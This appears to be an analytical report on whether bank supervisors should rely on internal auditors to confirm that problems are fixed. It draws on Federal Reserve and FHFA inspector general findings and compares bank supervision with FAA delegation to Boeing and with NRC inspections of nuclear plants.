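Researchers could learn more by comparing device makers' reports from before and after the change, with drug makers' reports as a control. Any effect should be largest at device makers that sell only in the United States, because no foreign regulator was reading their reports. However, device makers had two years' notice and may have changed their wording early. Drug makers also have little reason to show their reports to researchers.

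Bank auditors already write their reports knowing that examiners may read them, and some are still blunt, as Commonwealth Bank's auditors were about money laundering. But no one can know what they would have written for the board alone.

Examiners can look for softened language by comparing the audit report with the workpapers, but this fails if the auditors censor the workpapers too. The supervisor's reaction to findings probably also matters. If examiners turn every audit finding into an MRA, managers have a strong reason to fight over the wording. They have less reason if examiners don't issue an MRA when the auditors found the problem themselves and managers are fixing it on time.

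### Sharing legal advice with a supervisor

Some audit records contain legal advice. For example, an audit of overdraft fees might quote a memo in which the bank's lawyers warn that the fees may be illegal. Attorney-client privilege lets the bank keep that memo out of court. The privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the bank can't use it to hide what it charged.

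A company that shows a privileged document to a government agency normally loses the privilege against everyone, including customers who sue. K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court decision that took this view, as most courts have. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given privileged material to a Defense Department audit agency and argued that it had no choice. The court held that the disclosure was voluntary, even if the university had made its choice when it became a defence contractor.

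Under that rule, a bank would have to either refuse its examiners or risk having to give the memo to its customers' lawyers. In 2006 Congress added section 1828(x) to title 12 of the U.S. Code, which lets a bank give information to a supervisor in the course of supervision without losing any privilege it could claim against others. The section covers federal, state and foreign bank supervisors and, since 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks no longer have to choose between disclosure and privilege. The section doesn't cover the FDA, so a device maker that shows the agency a privileged memo can't use this protection.

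Section 1828(x) doesn't stop the supervisor from using the memo in an enforcement case against the bank. It also doesn't specify whether the supervisor can demand the memo. The banking agencies say they can. In 2001 the OCC's chief counsel said examiners' authority extended even to a bank's "self-evaluative" documents. In 1997 the Federal Reserve also claimed access to all records, but acknowledged that the courts would have to decide whether its authority overrides privilege.

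*Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a memo by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, argues that only an explicit act of Congress could override the privilege, and that section 1828(x) merely protects banks that share privileged material voluntarily. The firms found no case in which a court had let a federal agency compel disclosure of such material. They wrote the memo with the staff of a bank trade group, so it represents the industry's side. They concede that banks rarely refuse to share privileged material, because they fear damaging their relationship with the supervisor.

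The firms also worry that people may tell lawyers less if a supervisor can read the advice and pass it to prosecutors or Congress. The FDA has a similar concern about auditors. The issue could also affect internal audit directly, because a bank that wants to keep a sensitive review private has a reason to have lawyers run it.

Privilege does not help if someone steals the supervisor's copy. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), by the financial industry trade group SIFMA, cites cybersecurity incidents discovered at the Treasury in December 2024 and at the OCC two months later. It notes that firms know little about how a regulator stores, copies or deletes their data.

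In July 2026, the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC agreed on a common approach to highly sensitive information. Bank managers identify the material, and the agencies then consider extra precautions, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026). Such material includes network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the bank's systems. An internal audit of cybersecurity could contain both. The agencies keep access to the information throughout an examination. The Federal Reserve (2026) says they will tell affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this.

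### Keeping the roles separate

Close contact can change how auditors and examiners do their jobs, even when everything stays confidential. The Basel Committee warns that this contact should not undermine the independence of either, in fact or in appearance.

One risk is that the auditors come to act as the supervisor's agents. If staff notice that what they tell auditors soon comes up in examiners' questions, they may become as guarded with auditors as with examiners. The supervisor would then lose much of the inside knowledge that made the auditors useful.

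Requests from the supervisor also take up audit time. The understaffed bank had 35 audits a year left for its 200 lower-risk entries. If the supervisor's requests used ten of those, the bank would take eight years to audit all 200 entries instead of 5.7. The supervisor could limit this by taking large requests to the audit committee, which can pay for more auditors. The Committee also wants the relationship to be structured and transparent, and staff who know in advance what examiners may see are less likely to feel betrayed.

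The other risk is that examiners adopt the auditors' view of the bank. Suppose the auditors miss one serious problem in five, and so do the examiners. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given problem one time in 25. If the examiners accept the auditors' list of risks, both could miss it one time in five. In practice some of their mistakes will coincide anyway, because they have similar training and look at the same records.

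Examiners who adopt the auditors' view of a bank's risks may also adopt their mistakes. This danger is greater when a supervisor relies on internal audit, because it does fewer tests of its own that could reveal the mistakes. They are also harder to notice, since agreement between auditors and examiners looks like confirmation. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors were able to criticise an audit plan that left out independent risk management because they had their own view of where the bank was weak. Examiners can protect that view by ranking a bank's risks themselves before they read the auditors' ranking, then discussing the differences when they meet.

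## Can internal audit confirm that a supervisory problem is fixed?

Before a supervisor closes a finding, someone has to check that the bank has fixed the problem. Since October 2025 the Federal Reserve has told its examiners to leave most of that checking to the bank's internal auditors. The US housing finance regulator has required internal auditors to check fixes since 2013, and its inspector general has studied what examiners did with the auditors' work.

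### From finding to closure

Suppose examiners at the $40 billion bank discover that an employee in payments has two user accounts and can approve the same large transfer twice. They issue an MRA and set a date for correcting the problem. Managers write a plan to close the spare accounts and make the software reject a second approval from the same person. The examiners check whether the plan would fix the whole problem. If managers need more time, they have to ask for it. At large banks, the request must include reasons, a new date and interim milestones, according to *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Fed's inspector general.

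When managers think they have finished the repair, the internal auditors validate it. They might confirm that the spare accounts are gone, try to approve a test transfer twice, and search recent transfers for two approvals from one computer. The bank then sends the supervisor a closure package with the managers' evidence and the auditors' validation work. Examiners review the package, either close the finding or ask for more work, and record their reasons.

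When auditors validate a fix, they can check whether managers carried out the plan, whether the problem is gone, or both. If the plan covered the main payment system but not the instant-payment service, the auditors could truthfully report that managers had completed the plan, even though one employee could still send an instant payment alone.

Something similar happened at Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from lenders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has regulated and controlled it since 2008. The agency's inspector general traced the history of one MRA in *FHFA Failed to Ensure Freddie Mac’s Remedial Plans for a Cybersecurity MRA* (2018). FHFA issued the MRA in January 2012 because Freddie Mac was poorly prepared to keep critical functions running through a disruption such as a cyberattack. Freddie Mac's own auditors had reported the weakness in September 2010.

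Freddie Mac submitted three plans between 2012 and 2014. The auditors improved the last one by warning that the tests managers had in mind were too limited, and managers agreed to broader ones. But none of the three included a step to fix one deficiency listed in the MRA, the lack of a process for verifying and monitoring certain programmes. FHFA's examiners were supposed to judge whether the second and third plans would resolve the MRA, and they objected to neither.

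In October 2015 the auditors concluded that managers had completed the plan, but that the testing was not enough to give reasonable assurance that Freddie Mac was adequately prepared. FHFA closed the MRA in May 2016. The inspector general found that the examiners had reviewed the evidence themselves and had met FHFA's standard, which required them to check only whether the company had carried out its plan. But FHFA had no evidence that anyone had fixed the deficiency the plan left out.

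The auditors did fairly well in this case, since they found the problem first and qualified their own validation. The examiners made the main mistake by accepting the plans. A supervisor can reduce this risk by comparing the auditors' validation with the original finding as well as the plan.

Comparing the plan with the finding also helps, but examiners may do it carelessly. FHFA OIG's *Compliance Review of FHFA Assessments of MRA Remediation Plans* (2019) covered 35 plans that FHFA had accepted. Examiners had assessed 30 of them independently, but for the other five they had copied or summarised the company's plan and declared it adequate. One examiner's table had a column headed "Acceptable?" with "Yes" in every row.

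### How FHFA's examiners used the auditors' work

In April 2013, FHFA began requiring each company's internal auditors, or another independent party, to validate a repair before examiners closed the MRA. But FHFA OIG's *FHFA Requires the Enterprises’ Internal Audit Functions to Validate Remediation* (2018) found that the agency had not judged the overall effectiveness of either audit function since it took over supervision in 2008. FHFA's chief accountant called such a judgement a worthy goal but "a high bar", and said examiners had not done enough work to make it. The agency's guidance also did not explain when examiners could use the auditors' validation or how much weight to give it.

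To see what examiners did in practice, the inspector general reviewed 22 of the 78 MRAs that FHFA closed between January 2015 and October 2017. The results are in FHFA OIG's *FHFA’s Adoption of Clear Guidance* (2018):

- In 9 cases, the examiners' main workpapers cited the auditors' testing and showed none by the examiners.
- In 11 cases, the examiners had reviewed the validation, but their workpapers did not identify any testing by anyone. In two of these, the examiners wrote explicitly that neither they nor the auditors had tested the repair.
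- In 2 cases, the examiners had done their own testing, though in one of these they apparently left part of it to the auditors.

Nearly all the examiners and managers the inspector general interviewed said they "leveraged" the auditors' validation but did not "rely" on it. FHFA had drawn the same distinction in 2015, when it said examiners could leverage internal audit's work but could not rely on its testing. When the inspector general asked what the difference was, the answers varied. One manager said relying meant taking the auditors' word, while leveraging meant using their work as part of the examiner's own. But in the nine cases where only the auditors' tests appear, those tests replaced the examiners' own.

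The 11 cases are arguably more worrying than the nine because the examiners' file does not show whether anyone tested the repair, whereas somebody had at least tested it in the nine.

These figures may understate how much testing the examiners did, because the inspector general read only the key workpapers, and some tests may have been recorded elsewhere or not at all. In all but one of the 22 cases, the inspector general found some sign that the examiners had independently assessed the managers' or the auditors' work, but gave credit for any analysis, "however limited".

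The inspector general examined how FHFA closed MRAs but did not go back to check whether the 22 problems were still fixed. The evaluations show that examiners often had little evidence of their own, but they can't show that the auditors' validations were wrong.

### FHFA's response

The inspector general made four recommendations in the two evaluations, and FHFA accepted two. It agreed to tell examiners whether and when they could rely on internal audit, and to set out what steps they should take and when they should do their own tests. It rejected the other two, which were to judge periodically whether each audit function was effective, and to bar examiners from using the auditors' work until it had judged the function effective.

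One of FHFA's reasons was that examiners who knew the auditors had a good grade might rely on them completely. The inspector general replied that a grade was never meant to replace the examiners' own assessment. It did not change its position, and listed both refusals in its *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2019).

FHFA's worry was reasonable, because a grade protects against weak auditors but may also make examiners less careful with strong ones. FHFA responded by requiring examiners, from October 2018, to analyse the company's evidence themselves. They were also to review and consider the auditors' validation, but "must not rely on" it.

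FHFA OIG's *Compliance Review of DER's Assessments of Enterprise MRA Closure Packages* (2021) later checked whether examiners had complied in 14 of the 55 MRAs closed between November 2018 and September 2020. In all 14, examiners had determined that the company had completed every step of its plan. In 13, they had also done an independent analysis. For the other, the file had one line stating that the company had submitted enough information.

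This was an improvement in record-keeping and probably in care, but it's harder to know whether examiners tested more. To count as independent, an analysis had to be reasonably detailed and do more than repeat the company's account, but an examiner could meet that standard without testing anything. The review did not report how many of the 14 repairs the examiners had tested, so we can't compare that share with the 2 in 22 from the earlier sample.

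### The Federal Reserve makes reliance the default

The Fed allowed examiners to rely on auditors' validations well before 2025. According to a 2018 summary by FHFA's inspector general, the Fed's earlier guidance let examiners follow up a finding with a new examination, a targeted review, continuous monitoring or reliance on internal audit, depending on the problem. They could rely on internal audit only if they had rated it effective, and they had to review the relevant workpapers.

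In its October 2025 statement of principles, the Federal Reserve took away most of that choice. Six months later, Guynn and Williams issued the version now in force:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What examiners normally do | Rely on internal audit's validation if they rate the function satisfactory | Assess internal audit's validation and rely on it if it is satisfactory |
| When they may validate the repair themselves | The function is rated unsatisfactory | The function is ineffective or unsatisfactory, does not exist, or has not validated the repair |
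| Whether the repair lasts | Do not delay closure to find out, but monitor the repair afterwards | Do not delay closure, and do not test over time whether the repair lasts |
| If the problem returns | Hold the bank accountable | Issue a new finding or take stronger action |

The most important addition is the examiners' duty to assess the validation. Under the October text, whether they accepted it depended only on the grade of the whole audit function. If an audit function with a good grade had validated the payments repair by looking at one screenshot, examiners who followed the text literally would have had to accept it. Under the April text, they can decide that a screenshot is not enough.

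It is less clear what examiners may do next. None of the three exceptions in the April text covers a poor validation by a good audit function. Examiners could ask the auditors to redo the work. They could also argue that their own test would not be "duplicative" if the auditors had never done a proper one. A cautious examiner might hesitate to test without clearer permission.

The rule also covers MRIAs and the requirements in formal enforcement actions, so it applies to the most serious problems as well as minor ones. At the same time, Guynn and Williams restricted new safety-and-soundness findings to deficiencies that have caused significant financial harm or would create a significant probability of it. Auditors will therefore validate fixes to a bank's more dangerous problems. SR 13-1, the Fed's 2013 policy on internal audit, includes an instruction to consider extra work in high-risk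 areas, but the April text has no similar instruction for validations.

### Who checks that a repair lasts?

A repair can work when auditors test it and fail later. At the $40 billion bank, the payment software might reject double approvals during the test but stop rejecting them after an update resets the rule in the spring.

Under SR 13-1, internal auditors should test higher-risk repairs for long enough to show that they last. If they do, the 2013 policy and the 2026 principles can work together. Suppose the payments auditors test the new rule for four months, including after an update. The examiners can then close the MRA as soon as they have read the results, and making the bank wait through another four months of tests would be hard to justify.

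It is unclear what examiners should do when auditors test a repair for only a week. They could find the validation unsatisfactory because it falls short of SR 13-1. But the Fed has also told examiners to close findings as promptly as possible and not to test whether repairs last, and Guynn and Williams do not say whether a short testing period is a good enough reason to reject a validation. The Fed could settle this with a sentence confirming that a short testing period is a good enough reason.

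The April text also dropped the instruction to monitor repairs after closure. If a repair doesn't last, examiners are to issue a new MRA or take stronger action, but someone has to notice the failure first. The auditors might notice it on their next visit, or an examiner might while looking at something else. Otherwise the bank may find out through a loss. The new MRA would also have to meet the stricter standard for harm. If the payments repair only partly failed, examiners might only be able to raise it as an observation, which the bank could ignore.

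### The case for the change

The first argument for relying on internal audit is that it avoids duplicate work. If competent auditors have tested a fix properly, examiners who repeat the tests will usually get the same result, and they could have spent that time looking for new problems. This argument fits the priorities of Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who wants examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork.

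The second is that the Fed closed findings too slowly. Its inspector general sampled 15 findings at 13 institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. Six of the 15 came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare several banks on one subject, such as liquidity. After the banks sent in their evidence, examiners took several months to close five of those six and about six weeks to close the other.

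The Fed had no deadline for closing findings, but the inspector general considered several months too slow. Delay can leave a bank that has fixed its problem waiting for no reason. If the repair is inadequate, the problem continues and may get worse while the evidence goes unread.

However, examiners often left their review of a repair until the next annual horizontal review, and several groups then had to agree before the finding could close. The inspector general did not blame the delays mainly on examiners repeating the auditors' tests. The Fed could have avoided much of the delay, while keeping its own tests, by reviewing evidence when it arrived and requiring fewer approvals. The sample was also small and hand-picked. Of the nine findings that did not come from horizontal reviews, six were still open, and the three closed ones showed no pattern of delay.

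The argument from duplication is therefore stronger than the argument from delay, but it depends on auditors being as good as their grades. A Fed official told the inspector general that, as a rough benchmark, examiners review how effective an audit function is once every three years. Even with yearly checks in between, a grade could be well out of date when examiners use it to close a finding. The Fed is considering whether to change its guidance on assessing auditors. The inspector general suggested more frequent assessments but made no formal recommendations, because the Fed had already changed its approach.

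### Barr's objections

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who led its supervision until early 2025, criticized the October principles the following month in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), saying they would let banks decide whether the Fed should lift a finding. He said internal audit would replace the Fed's validation, and examiners would no longer determine independently whether a bank had met the terms of a finding or whether its changes would last.

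The April text partly answers this. Examiners now have to assess each validation, so a bank's auditors can't close a finding just by approving the repair. According to the Fed's inspector general, examiners will check whether the auditors' work was good and covered everything it should. The Fed therefore has an independent opinion of the auditors' evidence, but still no evidence of its own. However, the April text moves further from Barr's position on whether repairs last, because examiners may no longer test for that.

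Barr also cited FHFA as a precedent, quoting its inspector general's warning about using auditors' work "without a predicate supervisory conclusion". That conclusion would have been a judgement on whether the auditors were effective. The Fed does make that judgement, so this warning applies much less to it than to FHFA. FHFA's inspector general held up the Fed's practice at the time as a model.

In other respects, the precedent supports Barr. When FHFA had to choose a clear rule, it banned reliance on auditors' tests. Even when the agency said its examiners could not rely on those tests, they seldom recorded tests of their own. Fed examiners, whose instructions now favour reliance, will probably test even less.

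Barr's other main concern was the staff cuts at the Fed and the other banking agencies. He argued that experienced examiners take a long time to train and that losing them would slow the Fed's response to problems. The April text makes their experience more relevant to validation, because an examiner needs it to notice that auditors left out a test when their workpapers look in order.

Barr noted that the new approach would not apply to consumer compliance, where examiners check whether a bank treats its customers lawfully. He did not explain the exception. One possible reason is that customers bear much of the harm in those cases, as they did at Wells Fargo, so a bank loses less if it fixes the problem poorly.

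### How many failed repairs would get through?

Nobody has published the error rates of auditors' validations, but a made-up example shows what an independent check is worth. Suppose banks report 1,000 repairs, of which 800 are real and 200 have failed. The auditors pass 95% of the real repairs and 30% of the failed ones:

800 × 0.95 = 760 real repairs passed

200 × 0.30 = 60 failed repairs passed

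The auditors pass 820 repairs, but 60 of them (7.3%) have not fixed the problem. If the supervisor closes every finding that the auditors pass, about one in 14 closed findings will still be unfixed.

Suppose examiners test all 820 repairs themselves and are as accurate as the auditors. If their mistakes are unrelated to the auditors' mistakes, they pass 95% of the 760 real repairs, which is 722, and 30% of the 60 failed ones, which is 18. The share of failures among the repairs that pass falls to 18 ÷ 740, or 2.4%. The second check removes most of the remaining failures because a bad repair now has to pass two separate tests.

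The examiners also wrongly reject 38 real repairs, on top of the 40 that the auditors had already rejected, and those banks have to prove again that they fixed the problem.

If the examiners only reread the auditors' file, they will tend to miss the same problems the auditors missed. An auditor who tested the main payment system and never learned of the instant-payment service may leave a file that looks complete. Suppose that only 20 of the 60 failed repairs have a flaw that shows in the file, and that the examiners catch 70% of those. They stop 14 failures and miss 46. If they also reject 5% of the real repairs, 46 of the 768 repairs they accept, or 6.0%, are failures.

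| Who checks | Real repairs passed | Failed repairs passed | Failures as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit alone | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Internal audit, then examiners reread its file | 722 | 46 | 6.0% |
| Internal audit, then examiners test independently | 722 | 18 | 2.4% |

The first row is close to the October 2025 rule and the second to the April 2026 rule. The improvement from the first to the second depends on the share of flaws that show in the file, which I have set at a third for illustration.

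 The April rule gains more if auditors document their work well enough for examiners to see what is missing.

Examiners could also independently test a random quarter of the 820 repairs. About 6.2% of the remaining passes would then be failures, roughly the same as if the examiners had reread every file. They would also learn how often the auditors were wrong, which rereading can't reliably show.

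The result also depends on how many repairs fail. If the auditors were the same but 12% of repairs failed, as at Commonwealth Bank in early 2016, instead of 20%, about 4.1% of the repairs they passed would be failures. If 50% failed, 24% would be. Examiners therefore have most reason to do their own tests at banks with a record of poor repairs, even if the auditors there have a good grade.

### Pressure on the auditors

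The example assumes that auditors pass 30% of failed repairs regardless of what depends on their answer. But managers have more to gain from a favourable validation if it will also close the supervisor's finding. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported in March that regulators and risk professionals feared that supervision could come to depend too much on internal auditors, and that business units might put more pressure on the auditors as a result.

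These were warnings, and they came before the April text. But even moderate pressure could matter. If the auditors in the example passed half of the failed repairs instead of 30%, failed repairs would rise from 7.3% to 11.6% of those passed. An audit function can keep its reporting lines and good grade while this happens, so examiners would have to look for it in the validations themselves.

Another check is becoming weaker at some banks. Cope (2026) reports in *Audit committees get breathing room* that the FDIC has simplified its audit and internal control requirements for hundreds of community and regional banks. Some of them no longer need an outside opinion on their controls over financial reporting. Some banks have cut sample sizes or now test less often, while others have kept their full programmes. Cope expects regulators to look more to internal audit for assurance as the outside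 requirements ease.

### The OCC and the FDIC

The OCC and the FDIC have also moved towards issuing fewer findings. In October 2025 they proposed a rule that, as Barr describes it, would limit MRAs and enforcement actions mostly to material financial risks. A bank with very poor controls against money laundering might not get an MRA unless it had broken the law or examiners could point to actual or likely material financial harm. The proposal concerns which problems become findings, a separate matter from who checks the repairs.

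In 2018 the OCC set a stricter standard than the Fed does now for confirming that a bank had fixed a problem. It expected examiners to verify that the bank had made the correction and to validate that the correction was effective and would last. The OCC also had guidance on using internal audit's follow-up work, but did not publish it.

Guynn and Williams tell Fed examiners to rely as far as possible on the OCC, the FDIC or a state agency when one of those is the main supervisor of a bank within a larger group. If that agency has relied on the bank's auditors, the Fed's view of the group may also rest on the auditors' tests, which neither supervisor has repeated.

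### Results so far

The fall in the number of open findings at banks is weak evidence about reliance on auditors. Hill (2025), in *Fed Sees Shrinking Number Of Open Exam Findings At Banks*, reported broad declines in the first half of 2025, before the Fed issued the new principles. According to National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (2025), the Fed attributed the decline partly to its shift towards material financial risks and partly to banks' continuing work to fix problems.

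Later figures will be even harder to interpret. In early 2026 the Fed began reviewing all outstanding MRAs and MRIAs to decide which to keep, close, downgrade to non-binding observations or eliminate. It aimed to settle the clear cases by the end of March and the rest by mid-July, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Review Bank Oversight*. By early February it had received the auditors' validations for many open findings from past horizontal reviews. A fall in the total could therefore mean that banks fixed more problems, that auditors approved more repairs, or that the Fed no longer counts some problems as MRAs.

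The Fed has not published the share of closed problems that return, which would be a more useful figure. Even simpler questions can be hard to answer from its records. When a senior officer asked how long examiners took to validate repairs, staff had to collect the information by hand. The Fed's inspector general may review the new approach but has not committed to doing so.

FHFA's inspector general has dealt with a similar problem in its own work. It often closed recommendations based on FHFA's documents and assurances, without knowing whether the changes would work, so it set up an office to test some of the closed recommendations. The testing showed that examiners had merely copied or summarised the company's plan in 5 of 35 cases after FHFA had issued new guidance and the inspector general had closed the recommendation.

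The Fed could do the same with bank repairs by closing findings once internal auditors confirm the work, then having a separate team test a random sample of them a year later. Banks would have their findings closed promptly, and the Fed would learn how often auditors approve repairs that don't last. It would first have to relax its instruction that examiners should not test for this.

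## What happened when aviation and nuclear regulators used firms' own checks?

Federal Reserve examiners are supposed to assess the internal auditors' validation of a fix before closing a finding. Two other US regulators have used firms' own checks differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of an aircraft maker make official decisions on the agency's behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects each power plant's system for finding and fixing its own problems, and leaves most minor problems to that system.

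### Employees who certify for the regulator

A new airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets manufacturers do part of the certification work.

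At Boeing, engineers supply designs and test data to a separate unit, whose members decide whether the data meet the FAA's rules. Boeing employs these members, but they legally represent the FAA (*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, from the aviation blog View from the Wing). The FAA decides which functions they may perform and supervises and audits the unit.

This differs from internal audit, where auditors give their board an opinion that a bank supervisor can read before deciding what to do. When a member of Boeing's unit finds that a part complies, that finding is the official decision, so a mistake takes effect at once unless the FAA happens to review that piece of work.

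The FAA delegates because it could not do all the work itself. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better.

### What the inquiries found about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

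An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some members of its delegated unit and that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The following summer, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS from the FAA (Claims Journal, 2020).

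In a second report, in February 2021, the inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft model. Engineers in its Boeing office struggled to both do their own certification work and oversee Boeing's unit, and the FAA had no method for focusing its oversight on the riskiest work. The inspector general also found that the unit's structure did not ensure its members were adequately independent.

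The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and the FAA's capture by Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is partisan, but its central argument is hard to dismiss. If the certification complied with the rules, as Boeing and the FAA both suggested, then the rules allowed the approval of an aircraft model that crashed twice in less than five months.

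The pressure on the unit's employees and the FAA's ignorance of MCAS were separate failures. An employee who resists pressure can still judge only the information that Boeing's engineers provide. An FAA engineer who does not understand a system cannot tell which of the unit's findings to question. A bank examiner who relies on an audit of a complicated trading model has a similar problem.

### Protecting the people who check

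Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two enforcement cases involving its delegated unit. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had structured the unit improperly and had pressured or interfered with its members. The other involved pressure over an airworthiness inspection, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The sum was small compared with what Boeing may lose when a delivery is late.

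Congress had by then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which let the FAA impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members. The Act also gave the FAA a say in who joins a unit, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. Boeing had given the FAA too little of that information about MCAS. The Act also ordered an expert panel to review delegation at the makers of large aircraft.

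The Act left the basic conflict of interest in place, since the manufacturer still pays the people who certify its aircraft. Penalties work only if someone reports the pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee later reported, drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, that the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure on Boeing's unit. Whistleblowers also said Boeing had ignored warnings from its own specialist engineers.

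### What Boeing lost and regained

The FAA withdrew parts of Boeing's authorisation but never all of it. In November 2019 it took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787, which had production defects such as gaps in the fuselage.

The remedy suited the 787's problem but suited the MAX's less well, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of that design. FAA inspectors could have examined every new MAX perfectly and still approved aircraft with the flaw in MCAS.

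Final inspection can miss production faults too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft was a few months old, so it had left the factory while FAA staff were signing the certificate for every new MAX. A regulator gains little by taking back the final check if the fault is already hidden behind a cabin wall.

FAA officials had tried to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023, but the Alaska accident stopped the attempt. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections.

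The FAA was more careful the next time it delegated work to Boeing. It renewed the company's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The inspectors would also check that Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

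On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue all these certificates. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued them and the weeks when the FAA did. The FAA continues to inspect and audit production. The decision does not let Boeing approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the two MAX versions that were still awaiting certification.

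Alternating weeks let the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's, which most supervisors can't do when they decide to trust a firm's checks. Because the two sides inspected different aircraft, the FAA learned whether they found similar problems overall, but not whether Boeing's staff would have caught what an FAA inspector caught on the same aircraft. If both tended to miss the same kind of defect, their results would still match. Boeing's staff also knew they were being evaluated, so they may have been more careful than usual. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how closely the results matched.

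### How the NRC inspects a plant's own repairs

A nuclear plant has a corrective action programme, in which staff record problems, rank them by importance, look for causes and track repairs. Since everyone from maintenance workers to managers takes part, it is much broader than internal audit and much less independent. The plant's quality assurance audits are more like internal audit.

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. If an inspector notices a leaking pump, they examine the leak and check whether the plant's staff had already recorded it. If staff had walked past the leak for a month without recording it, that is also evidence of a weakness in the plant's own programme for finding problems.

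The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure in force since September, sets out four kinds of check. In most other inspections, inspectors spend 10 to 15% of their time on how the plant handles problems in the area they are inspecting. Twice a year they look for trends, such as a pump that keeps needing the same repair. They follow at least seven problems a year in depth, from cause to correction. Every three years a small team judges the programme as a whole, looking back at least five years for some problems.

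In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC responded to this near miss in 2003 by strengthening its routine reviews of how plants handle problems and adding reviews of long-standing problems.

Inspectors can also detect fear among staff by interviewing workers and long-term contractors, alone or in groups. They can ask whether people would raise a safety concern and whether they have heard of anyone suffering for doing so. Pressure of the kind found at Boeing may not appear in any document, so asking people is often the only way to learn of it. One warning sign is a sudden rise in allegations to the NRC about a plant, for example to at least double that year's industry average.

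The arrangement depends on an assumption, stated in the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2013), that if a plant is bad at correcting problems, the weakness will eventually show up in inspections or in its performance figures. That is reasonable as long as the NRC inspects enough to notice.

### The proposal to stop sending the team

A 2024 law required the NRC to find improvements in its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC staff responded in February 2026 with *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, which would cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

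One proposal was to end the team inspection of how plants correct problems, which then took place every two years. Resident inspectors would cover the same subjects in their yearly follow-ups, and a team would come only if a plant's programme showed signs of failing. A plant's self-assessment would not formally replace the team's assessment, but the NRC would depend more on the plant to notice its own weaknesses.

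The staff's best evidence came from ten years of findings, which the NRC grades by colour from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Inspectors had made 972 findings under the problem-correction procedure, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the team inspections. The staff also noted that the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 were about half as frequent as in the early 2000s.

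The comparison of white findings is a little unfair to the visiting teams. Resident inspectors are on site when equipment breaks and can follow up the failures that matter most. A visiting team looks for problems that develop slowly, such as repairs that managers keep postponing, and the comparison doesn't count any white findings it may prevent. The safety trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. Plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for roughly the same number of hours each year, so the trend can't show what happens when the NRC cuts those hours by 38%.

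The staff themselves listed several of the dangers. Smaller teams of inspectors may miss hidden faults, and inspectors with fewer hours may be slower to spot early signs of decline.

### What the commissioners decided

In *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued on 25 March, the NRC's commissioners kept the team but cut it from four members to two and limited it to examining the corrective action programme. It now comes every three years. In a presentation to inspectors, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy said that reviews of a plant's own audits and self-assessments had become optional, as had reviews of whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

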